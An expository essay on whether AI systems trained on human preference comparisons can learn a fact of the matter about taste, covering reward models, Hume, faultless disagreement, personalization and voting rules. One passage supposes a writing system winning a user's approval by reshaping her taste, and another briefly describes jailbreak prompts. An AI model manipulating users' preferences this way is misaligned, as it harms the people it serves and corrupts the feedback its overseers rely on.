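# Is There a Fact of the Matter for AI to Learn in Matters of Taste?

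## What it would mean to learn taste

A judgment of taste is a person's verdict that something is, for example, beautiful, elegant or well written, based on how it strikes them. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether such verdicts can be correct. The question now also matters for engineering, because companies train AI systems to write, design and draw by collecting people's judgments of taste and adjusting the systems to produce work that people judge more favorably. It is not obvious what those systems are supposed to learn beyond what particular people happen to like.

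Suppose a rater must say which of two short stories is better. Both answer the same prompt, both are grammatical and free of factual errors, and they are about equally long. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, contains 1,800 pairs of roughly this kind, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3. A text that was correct but followed a template earned a 1, a competent and predictable one a 2, and one original enough to publish a 3. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators ranked it the same way and the scores differed by a point or more. The texts were imperfectly matched for length (in English, the lengths of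 the preferred texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones), but with differences in grammar and factual accuracy screened out, the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same steps for writing poetry as for summarizing documents. People or models write pairs of answers to many prompts, and raters pick the answer they prefer in each pair. Engineers use those choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The writing model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them without a rater having to read them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

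Raters supply choices, while the reward model has to supply numbers. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each story a score, r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers story A to story B depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

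This is the logistic function of the difference. Two stories with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the formula by saying that each item has a latent strength, of which people's choices are a noisy reflection. This is already a small theory of taste, in which a story has some amount of quality and raters perceive it with some error, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. If 60 of 100 raters choose story A over story B, the fitted lead is about 0.4. The lead is the same whether all 100 raters lean slightly towards A and might choose differently tomorrow, or 60 love A, 40 love B, and none would ever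 switch. It therefore can't show whether the disagreement is noise, as in the first case, or a stable division between raters, as in the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", but yields a single score that depends on whom the developers sampled and which formula they fitted. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score also forces preferences into a line. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A usually beats C, whatever raters actually choose.

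Another limit is that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Adding 10 to every story's score leaves every predicted choice the same. So a reward model of this type can rank two stories without containing any information about whether either is good. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, the philosopher Alex King makes the parallel point that an account of beauty that starts from preference first explains "more beautiful than", and can explain "beautiful" only in terms of that comparison, if at all.

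Developers vary the training method. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had recorded which one in each pair was better, but not why. The team wanted a reward model that would write out an analysis before choosing, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasons. They kept about 1,400 cases in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story it read first. They added pairs that no human had judged but on which several language models agreed. They then used the reward model to train a story-writing model.

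In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare the final number with the known solution or run the program against a set of tests. If a rater prefers the wrong sum, anyone can show the mistake by adding. Stories have no such check independent of the raters. Li and colleagues say as much in their introduction, where they call the idea of a single "ground truth" meaningless in creative writing. A few pages later they reward their model for matching "the ground truth", meaning the label, which is the screenwriters' choice or, for the added pairs, the consensus of the language models. The slip is easy to make because training needs something to count as right, and for stories only the label is available.

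### The paradox of taste

Whether any label deserves that job is a much older question. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared two common-sense views. One is that feelings cannot be mistaken. A belief about the date of a battle can be false because it refers to a real event, whereas boredom with a poem refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, "all sentiment is right", and a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be right.

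Yet some verdicts strike nearly everyone as absurd. Hume compares anyone who ranks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton to someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He grants that some people may rank the two poets equally, but says nobody pays attention to their taste. The paradox of taste is that verdicts rest on feeling, and feeling seems unable to be wrong, yet some verdicts seem wrong.

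Hume adds that the equality of tastes sounds reasonable when two works are close in merit, and becomes ridiculous only when they are far apart. The Bradley-Terry curve used in training has much the same shape, since raters split when scores are nearly equal and nearly all agree when the gap is wide. But the curve describes only how often people choose each work. It gives a low probability that a reader will prefer Ogilby, whereas Hume thinks a reader who does is mistaken. To conclude that a rare preference is mistaken, we need a further premise, and theories of taste disagree about what that premise is, or whether there is one.

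The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes a problem with trying to dissolve the paradox by treating every verdict as a report of the speaker's own pleasure. On that view, a critic who calls a piece of music beautiful isn't recommending it to anyone. The encyclopedia's entry on *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003, revised 2023) contrasts verdicts on beauty with verdicts on wine. If one person enjoys sweet Canary wine and another does not, neither thinks the other is mistaken. But someone who gets no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets does seem mistaken, and would still seem so if most people got none either. The entry's "Big Question" in aesthetics is how a judgment based on pleasure can have a claim to correctness.

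### What could make a verdict correct

A fact of the matter is whatever makes one verdict correct and its opposite mistaken. In matters of taste, such a fact might be independent of people or depend on them, or it may not exist at all.

The most ambitious view is that beauty does not depend on anyone's response. On this view, as Hanson (2018) explains in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, Venice would be beautiful even if nobody enjoyed it, and even if ideally placed observers would not enjoy it. Observers would at best be "trackers" of its beauty and never "determiners" of it. Raters would then be instruments, like thermometers, and a model could in principle discover that every one of them had misread a story. Hanson reports that the view has few supporters, if any, although many philosophers accept its counterpart in ethics, and argues that this difference is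 surprisingly hard to justify. Even if the view is true, it gives a training team little to work with, because a rater's reading of a story can only be checked against other readings, whereas a thermometer can be checked against boiling water.

Most philosophers of art who think verdicts of taste can be correct take beauty to be response-dependent, meaning that a thing is beautiful because of how specified people would respond to it under specified conditions. The usual model is colour. An apple is red because people with working eyes see it as red in ordinary light, and a person who takes it for grey in a dark room is mistaken, even though redness depends on human vision. If beauty is like this, a learner can be right or wrong about it. But which of two stories is better may depend on whether the specified people are one reader, a million readers or a dozen critics, and on whether they read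 once on a phone or twice with care.

King shows that the specification can itself contain a value judgment. On a dispositional theory, a beautiful thing is one that tends to please under conditions that a scientist could describe without using words like "good" or "sensitive". On a fittingness theory, a beautiful thing is one that it would be fitting to take pleasure in. King thinks the fittingness theory better matches how people talk about beauty, because a great many normal people in normal conditions can be wrong about what is beautiful, whereas it would be surprising if they were wrong about what is red. But on that theory, developers couldn't tell from recorded responses alone which ones were fitting, so they would need a view about that before collecting any data.

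Finally, there may be no fact of the matter. A. J. Ayer held that moral statements express feelings rather than state facts, and J. L. Mackie held that people who make them are trying to state facts but always fail. Hanson notes that both thought their theories applied easily to aesthetics. If so, a model could still learn very accurately who likes what, but not which story is better. The developer would have to choose whose tastes the model should satisfy, and no evidence about the stories could show that choice to be mistaken.

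### Target and proxy

The target of training is what developers intend a system to track, and a proxy is something measurable that they use in its place. In arithmetic the two are nearly the same, but in matters of taste developers often name only the proxy. For example, LitBench, a test of creative writing that *Beyond Correctness* criticizes, measures quality by Reddit upvotes. Developers can use upvotes this way without believing that upvotes are what make writing good, but they ought then to say what the upvotes are evidence of.

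Developers occasionally explain what they mean by taste. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the AI company Anthropic on what it meant by calling a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, "more tasteful". The spokesperson said the model's work comes closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". This is a response-dependent target, since it depends on how experienced practitioners would judge the work, not on what the customer likes or what most people would vote for. By this standard, a customer who prefers the garish version of a set of slides is wrong about which version is better.

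A reward model is built to predict choices, and predicting what people will like is different from judging what is good. A publisher can be sure that a novel will sell and still think it dreadful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that food experts know what will please a certain kind of palate, and that there is no sense of "correct" in which the majority could be wrong about that, but the majority could be wrong about beauty.

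How much this matters for a model depends on the target. If the target is the raters' own response, accurate prediction is all that correctness requires. The model need not feel anything, just as a person can call a film good on a trusted friend's word. The encyclopedia allows for such second-hand verdicts, so long as they lead back to somebody's response. But if the target is how better readers would respond, or how the same readers would respond on a second reading, then a perfect predictor of the raters has learned their mistakes along with everything else. (Standard reward models are far from perfect predictors here: on the pairs in *Beyond Correctness* they pick the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time.)

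The wording of the question also matters. Raters asked "Which do you like more?" report their liking, but if they are asked "Which is better?" they have to make a judgment, and may honestly choose the option they like less. The Bradley-Terry formula fits both sets of answers equally well, and you can't tell from the resulting scores which question the raters were answering.

### Taste that results can check

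AI researchers also use the word "taste" for a skill that raises none of these difficulties. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measure the experimental part of it. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the tested model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next, within a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

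In this test, the score on held-out data settles who chose the better experiment, so an expert who picks the one they find far more elegant can still lose to a model that ran the other. The test deliberately uses tasks that are easy to verify. It leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving, where outcomes are slower and murkier. In four tasks, the models also had to work without seeing the scoring rule, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant.

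Jaffe and Sherburn contrast their test with TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic that scores models by their agreement with experienced researchers. It consists of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. This scoring method is much closer to the rater with the two stories. But someone could in principle carry out both proposals and see which one they learned more from, while the stories allow no such further test.

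For writing, pictures and design, then, developers need another account of what training should aim for, and philosophers have proposed five main candidates. If taste is individual, a system should learn what pleases the person it is working for. If votes settle it, the better story is the one more people would choose, and the pooled comparisons already measure the right thing. Hume held that good judges settle it, so the target would be the joint verdict of practised, perceptive and unprejudiced critics. Others look to the standards of a craft and would have a system learn what screenwriters or typographers have come to count as good work. Immanuel Kant held that anyone who makes a judgment of taste demands everyone's agreement, but that no proof can compel it. If he is right, a model may be able to learn every verdict on record and still have no rule for the next one.

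## The view that taste is each person's own

Ana reads a poem and says it is moving. Ben, who has read it just as carefully, says it isn't. They point out lines to each other and read it again, but they still disagree. On the view that taste is each person's own, only Ana's taste can make her verdict correct or mistaken, and the same goes for Ben. An AI system could still learn how each of them responds, but once it knew that, there would be no further question about which of them was right.

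On this view, Ana can still be wrong about the poem. She may have read it in the week her dog died, when almost anything would have made her cry. If it doesn't move her in an ordinary week, her verdict was wrong by her own taste. Mag Uidhir and Oliveira argue in *Aesthetic Higher-Order Evidence for Subjectivists* that a person can have evidence that their own verdict is wrong, even if the truth of such verdicts is relative to the individual.

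### The argument from faultless disagreement

The main argument for the view is that Ana and Ben may both be without fault. The philosopher Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. The argument has three premises:

1. Ana and Ben disagree. There is a single claim, that the poem is moving, which she believes and he rejects.
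2. Neither of them has made a mistake.
3. If something made the claim correct or incorrect for everyone, one of them would have made a mistake.

It follows that nothing makes the claim correct or incorrect for everyone.

Kölbel supports the second premise by comparing how people treat different kinds of dispute. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that someone has miscounted, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A realist, who thinks there is one correct answer about the poem, can reply that Ana and Ben both judged as well as anyone could and that one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how a flawless method could lead to a false belief when neither of them has overlooked any evidence. Careful historians can get the date of a battle wrong because the records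 have burned, but nothing in the poem is hidden from Ana or Ben. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, but Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

There is also a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. If the poem is moving, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. Besides ordinary logic, the proof assumes only that believing something untrue is a mistake and that "it is true that the poem is moving" holds exactly when the poem is moving. Anyone who says that neither Ana nor Ben is at fault must either deny that they really disagree or reject a step in the proof.

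### Three accounts of the dispute

Contextualists deny that Ana and Ben are disputing a single claim. On the simplest version of this view, Ana has said that the poem moves her, and Ben has said that it doesn't move him. Both statements are true, so the proof does not apply.

The usual objection is that, on this view, people whose tastes differ don't disagree, just as Ana and Ben don't disagree if she says "philosophy is my field" and he answers "philosophy is not my field". Kölbel adds a test that involves only one person. Suppose that on Monday Ana believes both that a poem is moving and that it moves her. On Tuesday she rereads it and starts to find it manipulative. On Wednesday she thinks her first belief was false and her second was true, since the poem did move her at the time. The contextualist has to say that the two beliefs were the same, so both were true.

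Contextualists have several replies. Dan López de Sa suggests that people who argue about taste presuppose that they are alike, so that if the poem moves one of them, it should move the other. Tim Sundell suggests that they may be arguing about which standard to apply, just as two people who know a man's exact height can argue about whether he counts as tall. *Disagreement about Taste*, which defends a form of contextualism, holds that neither reply fully explains why the conflict still seems real once people understand that their tastes differ. It explains this as a practical conflict, which remains because people are disposed to coordinate on such matters. If Ana and Ben have to choose a poem for a funeral, they can agree completely about how each of them reacts to the poems and still disagree about which one to choose.

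Relativists about truth say that there is a single claim whose truth varies between perspectives. Kölbel compares this to the view that a tensed claim such as "it is raining" can be true at one time and false at another. "The poem is moving" can likewise be true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's. Kölbel replaces the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue with the principle that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue from one's own perspective. Ben's belief that the poem isn't moving is untrue only from Ana's perspective, so he has made no mistake.

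But if Ana's and Ben's beliefs are each correct by the only standard that applies to them, it is unclear what they have left to settle. Peter Lasersohn and John MacFarlane defend a version of the view in which a claim's truth depends on the perspective of whoever is assessing it. From Ana's perspective, Ben's denial is false, and she can say so. This gives her grounds to disagree with him, but she then has to explain how he can believe something false without being mistaken.

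Expressivists hold that Ana is voicing an attitude, as she might by sighing. On Ayer's version, the attitude is neither true nor false, and she and Ben have no real dispute about value. Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated version lets such judgments contradict each other. Kölbel replies that the proof can then be restated without the word "true", using only the principle that if the poem isn't moving, it is a mistake to judge that it is. He thinks Blackburn would want to accept that principle.

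### When arguing about taste has a point

Andy Egan, in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010), explains why some arguments about taste make sense and others don't, even if taste is each person's own. Ben can sincerely accept Ana's claim that the poem is moving only if he thinks he is disposed to be moved by it, and she can accept his denial only if she thinks she isn't. Neither can accept both claims, so they really do disagree. When they argue, they are trying to reach the same view about their own dispositions, which makes sense only if those dispositions are alike and they have reason to think so.

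Ana and Ben often do have reason to think their tastes are alike. Ben may have read the poem on a noisy train, or missed who is speaking in the last stanza. Once Ana has ruled out such explanations, she should conclude that their tastes differ, and retreat to "well, it's moving to me". Egan contrasts this with a dispute over whether Caesar had more than 1,000 fleas on him when he crossed the Rubicon, which is pointless because nobody can find out the answer or has much reason to care. If Ana and Ben's tastes really do differ, their dispute is pointless because each already has the view that is right for them.

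One objection is that Ana should give up as soon as Ben disagrees, because he knows his own feelings better than she does. Egan replies that the disposition in question may be one Ben can be wrong about, such as how he would respond with more experience of poetry. Egan also thinks it can be worth continuing to argue when people need to reach a common view, as when a couple are choosing a sofa.

Defenders of individual taste can use this to respond to Hume's example of the reader who ranks Ogilby level with Milton. They can say we dismiss that reader because we are confident that reading both poets properly would change the reader's mind. But if it wouldn't, the view implies that the reader is not mistaken, which many people will find hard to accept.

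*Disputing Taste* argues that contextualism and relativism both explain faultless disagreement well, so we need other evidence to choose between theories. It proposes three further facts to explain: aesthetic disputes focus on objects, they involve long exchanges of reasons, and they help to form and regulate aesthetic practices. Egan's account explains the exchange of reasons well, since Ana's remarks about the last stanza may bring out a response that Ben was already disposed to have. It is less clear why two people who are really comparing themselves would spend the whole evening talking about the poem.

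### What ordinary people think

Philosophers have usually assumed that common sense is against the individual view. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said one of the two people was correct and the other was not. Another 41% said both were correct, and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here. The 7% were the least confident in their answer.

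The "one is correct" answer was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said that both people were correct, while in South America 69% said that neither was. So, as Cova and colleagues point out, the study doesn't show that people share a folk theory of taste.

The wording of the question affected the results. In a follow-up with 214 Americans, 70% said that one person was correct when the dispute was over whether a distant tower was round, against 13% when it was over whether a painting was beautiful. The painting figure rose to 23% when the speaker said "This painting is beautiful" instead of "I find this painting very beautiful". People treat the two disputes differently, but 30% did not say that one person was correct even about the shape of a tower, so the question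 probably understates how many people believe in correct answers.

In *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, Andow (2021) notes another problem. Someone who thinks only that beauty differs in some important way from ordinary facts can say so only by rejecting the "one is correct" answer. In an earlier study of a dispute about Van Gogh's sunflower paintings, Andow had let some participants rate each statement separately. On reanalysis, 48% agreed with at least one statement implying that one side was wrong, which is well above 7% but still not a majority.

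Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, object that the surveys measure the wrong thing. On their reading, the paradox of taste is that people say there is no disputing about taste but still argue about it and defer to experts. A survey that finds people endorsing the proverb confirms the first part without testing whether they argue and defer. Cova and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and replied that people who argue about taste don't necessarily have a hidden belief in correct answers. Ana may instead be trying to change Ben's attitude, or to direct his attention so that he sees the poem as she does.

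Neither the surveys nor the behaviour can show whether there is a fact of the matter, since most people could be wrong about that. The surveys do weaken one argument for realism, which is that it best explains what everybody already believes. They may also matter to developers, because a rater who thinks nobody can be wrong about beauty may well say which poem they like more, even when asked which is better.

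### A reward function for each user

If the individual view is right, a system should learn a separate reward function for each user. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the single score r(A) becomes r_u(A), the score user u would give to A.

A reward model usually learns from thousands of comparisons, but few users will make more than a handful. Developers therefore need to use what they know about other people to learn a new user's taste quickly.

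One way to do this is to build each person's reward function from a small set of shared scorers:

r_u(x) = w_1 s_1(x) + w_2 s_2(x) + ...

Developers fit the scorers, s, to everybody's comparisons, and then estimate only the weights, w, for each new user. Suppose there are two scorers, one for emotional directness and one for restraint. An elegy scores 2 for directness and 0 for restraint, and a dry, witty poem scores 0 and 2. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her total is 1.6 for the elegy and 0.4 for the witty poem, so the model predicts a 77% chance that she prefers the elegy. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the model predicts a 23% chance that he prefers it. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of people with Ana's weights and people with Ben's would give both poems the same score, and so would predict a 50% chance for everyone.

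If every reader were either an Ana or a Ben, we could tell which with about 96% accuracy from nine comparisons as clear as this one. Real readers differ in many more ways, so learning their tastes would take more comparisons. A mixture can also represent only tastes that combine the shared scorers. If Ben loves a certain kind of bad rhyme that no scorer detects, no choice of weights will capture his taste.

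The other common approach is to learn a user representation, a list of numbers that summarizes a person's taste. One network takes a few of Ana's past choices and produces the list, which the reward model uses as an input along with the prompt and the answer. Developers train the two together on many users, so that a list made from some of a person's choices helps predict the rest. This can capture tastes that a weighted sum can't, but it is hard to tell from the numbers what the system has learned about Ana's taste.

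Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe differences in preference between people and contexts as a motivation for personalized reward models. But their experiments show that not all of a shared model's errors come from differences in individual taste. They trained ten language models as shared reward models on a public set of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. The best score rose to 0.84 when they added four pieces of information about each answer, none of which depended on who the rater was: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. Although these were not judgments of poetry, developers modeling taste should likewise compare a personalized model with a good shared model before attributing any difference to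 individual taste.

A personalized system may tell Ana that a poem is moving and tell Ben that it isn't. Egan's distinction between two uses of words like "moving" and "tasty" explains why this need not be a contradiction. A parent who says "those puréed green beans sure are tasty" is speaking from the baby's perspective, and is being sincere even if they would hate the beans themselves. Likewise, the system is speaking from Ana's perspective when it talks to her and from Ben's when it talks to him, and it can be wrong about either of them.

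### Tastes that change

Suppose Ana used to love ornate poems and now prefers plain ones. In her first 40 comparisons she chose the ornate poem 36 times, and in her last 10 she chose it once. A model that weights all 50 equally will estimate a 74% chance that she picks the ornate poem, but the chance is now closer to 10%. Developers can reduce this error by giving recent choices more weight.

It is harder to say whether Ana's old choices were mistakes. On simple contextualism, they were correct reports of the taste she had then. But Ana may think she was wrong, as she does in Kölbel's example, perhaps because she used to mistake difficulty for depth. If so, other verdicts she hasn't revisited are suspect too, and a system might do well to discount them before she reconsiders them. Her choices look the same in the data either way, so the system would have to ask her whether she thinks she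 was wrong.

The system may also cause the change. Egan says you can get someone to correctly believe that they are green by holding up a mirror, if they are green already, or by using a bucket of paint, if they aren't. A writing system can likewise get Ana's approval by finding out what moves her, or by changing her until what it writes moves her. If developers measure success by her approval at the end of the year, they can't tell which it did.

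They could instead judge the system by the taste Ana had at the start. But by that standard, the system would fail if she came to love something new for good reasons, as people do when a friend lends them a book. So developers need a way to tell good influences from bad ones. Nguyen's *Debunking Taste* discusses attempts to discredit tastes by their origins, such as "You only like jazz because you're a pretentious hipster." Such arguments often try to show that a taste came from a process that had nothing to do with real aesthetic value. On the individual view, there is no such value apart from somebody's taste, so developers can't use this test. The natural substitute is to ask Ana whether she still endorses her taste once she knows how she got it, but she would be judging by the taste the system gave her.

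Asking what Ana would like after ideal reflection may not help either. Egan describes a person whose taste could improve in either of two equally good directions, with nothing yet settling which. A push one way then determines which taste that person ends up with. If Ana is in this position, there is no fact about her ideal taste for the system to discover, because the system will help create it.

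Finally, some users want their taste improved. If Ana asks for help learning to enjoy difficult poetry, a reward function fitted to her present choices will score difficult poems low, and a system that maximizes it will keep giving her easy ones. The individual view can allow for her request, since the wish is hers too. The target could be what she would respond to after a year of practice. But Ana can't yet supply the comparisons she would make then, so developers would have to predict them from people who have already had that kind of practice. They would also have to decide which kind of practice counts as improvement, since a year of reading greeting-card verse would change her taste too. They could leave that decision to Ana by letting her name a critic whose taste she wants to acquire. She would then have chosen the standard, but the system would have to learn the critic's taste.

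## The view that votes settle it

On the view that votes settle matters of taste, the better poem is the one that more people choose. A magazine that has to print the same poem for every reader, for example, can ask them to vote. If the view is right, developers can pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model on them, without working out what each person likes.

Votes have several advantages as a standard. Anyone can check the result by recounting them, which isn't possible with a critic's judgment. Each person counts once. Developers don't have to choose experts, so they aren't tempted to pick ones who share their own taste. Votes also measure whether audiences enjoy a work, and most people who write or design things want their audience to enjoy the result. Votes can also match expert judgment. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the team that created Chatbot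 Arena, a website where the public compares answers from anonymous AI models, showed such agreement for the site's votes.

But the view has the awkward consequence that Ogilby would be the better poet if most readers came to prefer him to Milton. A defender can accept this, or claim only that votes are good evidence of which poet is better.

### When a majority is good evidence

The classic argument that majorities are good evidence is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, independently of the other voters. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as more people vote. If each voter has a 55% chance, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more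 than 99.9% of the time.

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, so it can't help show that there is one about poems. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Jury Theorems* (2021), mentions judgments of taste as a possible exception, because they might express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. The theorem also requires the correct answer to be independent of the vote, so someone who thinks that winning the vote makes a poem better can't appeal to it. On that view, the majority would be right even if every voter had tossed a coin.

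Even if one poem really is better, the other two assumptions may fail. If most readers fall for the same sentimental ending, so that each has only a 45% chance of picking the better poem, a majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. Even when they vote in secret, people who studied the same poets at school tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their votes may carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe later theorems that allow for shared influences. These support the conclusion that larger groups tend to do better, but not that huge groups are infallible.

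The encyclopedia entry also describes Michael Morreau's theorem about grades, using the beauty of a painting as an example. Voters call the painting beautiful, neutral or ugly, and the group adopts the middle grade. Adding voters makes that grade more reliable if each voter's bias towards overrating or underrating is smaller than their chance of getting the grade exactly right. This condition is hard to meet for the highest and lowest grades. Nobody can overrate a painting that deserves the top grade, so every mistake is an underrating, and each voter needs a better-than-even chance of grading it correctly.

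### If there is no correct answer

Votes may still be a good way to choose, partly because they are fair. The magazine's readers all get the same back cover, so it is reasonable to give them an equal say, as friends do when they pick a film. But fairness is a reason to print the winning poem, not to call it better, and it matters less when people could each get what they prefer. AI companies do have to make some shared choices, such as how a chatbot writes before it knows anything about the user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit every preference. A vote on the default would give an equal say only to the people who took part.

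The other reason is that perhaps the magazine should print whichever poem its readers would enjoy most overall. *Jury Theorems* discusses votes in which people judge only what is best for themselves. Some will misjudge this, as Ana did in the week her dog died, but under suitable assumptions a large majority will still tend to find the option that is best for most people. But that option may not produce the most enjoyment overall, since 55 readers may slightly prefer one poem while 45 love the other.

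### What pooled votes compute

Developers have to turn the votes into a ranking, and a reward model trained on pooled comparisons may not rank the majority's favorite first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a mixed population ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

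Suppose 100 readers compare four texts. Fifty-five of them rank the texts P, M, N, O, and the other 45 rank them M, N, O, P. P beats every rival by 55 votes to 45, so its average win rate is 55%. M loses to P but beats N and O by 100 votes to 0, so its average is (45 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 81.7%. The reward model therefore puts M first. Its fitted scores are about 1.23 for M, 0.20 for P, −0.04 for N and −1.37 for O, and they predict the following win rates:

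| | against P | against M | against N | against O | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, actual | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| P, predicted | – | 26% | 56% | 83% | 55% |
| M, actual | 45% | – | 100% | 100% | 81.7% |
| M, predicted | 74% | – | 78% | 93% | 81.7% |

Fitting the model makes the averages match. If a text's predicted wins add up to less than its actual wins, raising its score improves the fit, so the score rises until the totals are equal. Since a text with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, the text with the higher average must end up with the higher score. But individual predictions can be badly wrong. The model predicts that 74% of readers will choose M over P, when only 45% do.

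Putting M first isn't obviously a mistake. Every reader ranks M first or second, whereas 45 rank P last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda rewards broad acceptability, and that its critics think it favors bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate. A system trained this way may learn to write stories that nobody strongly dislikes.

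The votes don't show whether P or M would give readers more enjoyment in total. Suppose P's supporters would rate P 10 out of 10 and M 3, while the other readers would rate M 3 and P 0. Then P's total is 550 and M's is 300. If P's supporters would instead rate P 6 and M 5, and the others would rate M 8 and P 0, P's total is 330 and M's is 635. Readers would choose between P and M the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction. They also show that Borda recovers it if readers' ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every text. But a text like P, which divides readers much more than its rivals do, breaks that condition.

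The ranking also depends on which texts developers include. If readers had compared only P and M, P would have come first. Adding N and O puts M ahead of P, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This matters when a language model supplies the candidates, since it may produce many slight variations on one story. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives a text less weight when the set contains many similar ones. Developers then have to decide what counts as similar, which is hard in poetry, where changing one word can ruin a line.

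Readers who understood the method could exploit it. If P's 55 supporters pretended to rank the texts in the order P, O, N, M, then M's average would fall to 45% and P would come first.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a separate score for every text. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can lead a simple reward model to rank one text above another even though every rater prefers the other. How people label the data matters too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison. Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's,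 which ranks texts by the number of two-way contests they win. P wins all three of its contests, so what looks like data cleaning would move it from second place to first.

### Other ways to count

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each text a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, it estimates an average and a spread for each text, and training adjusts both to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the example, P wins 55% of its comparisons whether its rival is M, which does well, or O, which does badly. A wide spread for P can explain both results, which a single score can't. The method can therefore detect that a text divides readers without data on who the readers are.

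The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the data didn't show the model which question they had answered. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences in how raters judged them. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method had detected the conflict. It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers used a second version of the method and scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging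 helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

This caution makes sense for harmful answers, but in writing it would favor M even more strongly, because the bottom of P's range comes from the 45 readers who rank P last. Developers can know that a text is divisive without knowing whether they should avoid it.

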